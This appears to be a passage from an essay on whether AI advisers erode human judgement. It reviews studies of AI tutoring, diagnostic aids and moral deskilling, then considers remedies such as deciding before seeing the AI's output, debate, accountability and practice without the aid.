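*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in about half their lessons. In those lessons, teachers set the aims, pupils worked in pairs with a version of Gemini that mostly responds with questions, and the class then discussed the work. Scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most.

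In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) presents this as a way of protecting critical thinking, because Gemini gave direct solutions in only about 2 per cent of its messages. But the test covered the mathematics curriculum, not whether pupils could tell when Gemini was wrong or when to stop trusting it. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from pair work and discussion.

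Encouraging students to use an AI assistant may not be enough to raise their scores. In a randomised trial at a selective university in Chile, econometrics students encouraged to use their course's assistant reported using it more, but their midterm results did not improve. Yet in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed their own AI tools. Students couldn't use AI on these assessments, which were typically supervised written exams.

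These results don't contradict one another, because the teaching, the tools and the students all differed. Bastani's comparison supports the conclusion that tutors help when they withhold answers, but the Sierra Leonean trial can't confirm it, because it compared its tutor only with ordinary lessons. University exams are also an indirect measure of judgement, since students can do well in many of them by remembering what they were taught.

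### Judgement itself

These studies support Smith's third step for skills that resemble parts of judgement, such as spotting a growth, finding an error and persisting with a problem. None of them measured judgement directly, so the step remains a plausible extrapolation for judgement as a whole.

Preserving human judgement can also lead to worse decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written, open-ended diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors kept their own judgement and gained almost nothing from a much more accurate model. If the same happened with real patients, some would be worse off because their doctors hadn't deferred to the model.

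Smith expects the benefits of human judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve. Suppose a machine adviser is wrong in one case in ten and an official catches half its mistakes. An audit of 200 cases will find about ten that she corrected. If the adviser is wrong in one case in 1,000, the same audit will probably find none, and her work will look like a waste of money. She will also have had almost no practice at catching mistakes.

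### Moral skill

Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she argues that people become honest, patient or fair partly through practice, much as they learn a craft. Machine tools took over work that had taught machinists their craft, and she worries that automation could also take over activities that teach moral skills. Looking after a sick parent is tiring and often dull, but it gives people practice in noticing what someone else needs. If a robot does most of the caring, they may get too little of it. Vallor doesn't think this is inevitable, since technology could also give people more time and support for caring well.

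Councillors could lose skill in the same way if the adviser condenses every angry letter into a neutral sentence. They would save hours but get less practice in listening to people who are angry with them, and the practical wisdom that Aristotle described requires experience of such cases. Little direct evidence exists on whether moral skill declines in this way. It would be hard to collect because, while a hospital can count adenomas, nobody records the insults a councillor fails to notice, and she is unlikely to notice the decline herself.

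*Offloading Ourselves* raises similar worries about private life. Brian Boyd wrote it with two contributors as the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. Its opening argument, published in The New Atlantis (2026), is that people should ask "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before asking what to do about AI. Each of its six sections poses a question, on matters such as learning, memory, agency and love, according to *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger's review for the Hastings Center. The document assumes that habits shape moral life, so it considers which habits people give up when they hand a task to a chatbot.

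Its proposals are mostly about what to protect. It distinguishes using AI to advance science, as with the protein-folding program AlphaFold, from learning to think like a scientist, which students have to do themselves. It argues that schools should educate free citizens who think independently, instead of graduates who can't manage without AI. It borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's image of people so used to plastic flowers that a real one surprises them, and warns that smooth, tireless machines could make people impatient with one another.

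These proposals fit Smith's first ground, that taking part in her own life is valuable to a person. They leave her to decide which habits are worth the trouble, and reasonable people will choose differently. Berlinger herself appreciates that somebody designed an AI to show empathy, since people and institutions often don't show it. The document is less useful to an official, because the descendants' claim on the council doesn't depend on whether councillors find reading letters fulfilling.

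### Remedies and their tests

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have tested several remedies for the related problem of people following an aid when it is wrong.

The simplest way to keep one's own judgement is to decide before seeing the AI's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Some had to choose before seeing its advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists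 who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

With a much better adviser, that stubbornness would reduce accuracy. Still, an official who writes down her own answer gets practice, and she can later check the cases where she and the adviser differed. Sánchez similarly recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses first and treat the output as one piece of evidence. These experiments measured immediate decisions, so they can't establish whether the habit preserves judgement over years.

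Another remedy is to have the aid make the best case for each side. The agent in the coin-flip trial argued for only one option. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time when two experts argued for opposing answers, and 74 per cent of the time when they heard one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The experts were human and the questions had right answers, so the result may not apply to choices about murals. Researchers could test this by repeating the coin-flip trial with an agent that argues both sides, and checking whether the order of the arguments or the agent's final preference still affects people's choices.

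A council could also require members to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the adviser. This directly addresses Smith's second step, because deferring would no longer be easier than disagreeing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of over-reliance when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a theoretical model of managers' judgement in which accountability is also the deciding condition. In the model, managers in a hurry let AI think for them, but those who have to justify a decision use it to test their reasoning.

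Requiring people to justify their decisions has an obvious weakness, because the AI adviser can write the justification too. Nordqvist suggests asking whether the person responsible can explain the decision without the system's help. A councillor who has to answer residents' questions aloud can't easily rely on text the system wrote, but answering them takes time that a busy council may not have.

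Practice without the aid is the most direct remedy, but switching it off occasionally may not be enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate on those days still fell. Practice probably needs feedback as well. Doctors could search recordings in which colleagues have already identified every growth, and judges could work through closed cases, where mistakes harm nobody, and compare their reasoning with the judgment. Exams without AI can also identify who needs the practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, suggests that contests that forbid AI screen out people who use it as a substitute for practice but not those who use it to support their practice.

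All these remedies apply only after someone has put a question to the official. Smith warns that systems that prepare the record can settle, before the official exercises any judgement, which questions reach her, and that reviewing outcomes won't reveal this. The council's executing system, for example, writes the report on which the members vote. They could make up their minds before reading the adviser's opinion, hear both sides and give excellent reasons, and still never learn that the descendants had asked for a second painting on the opposite wall. To catch this omission, a member of staff would have to pick some of the original letters at random and check whether the report includes what they ask for.
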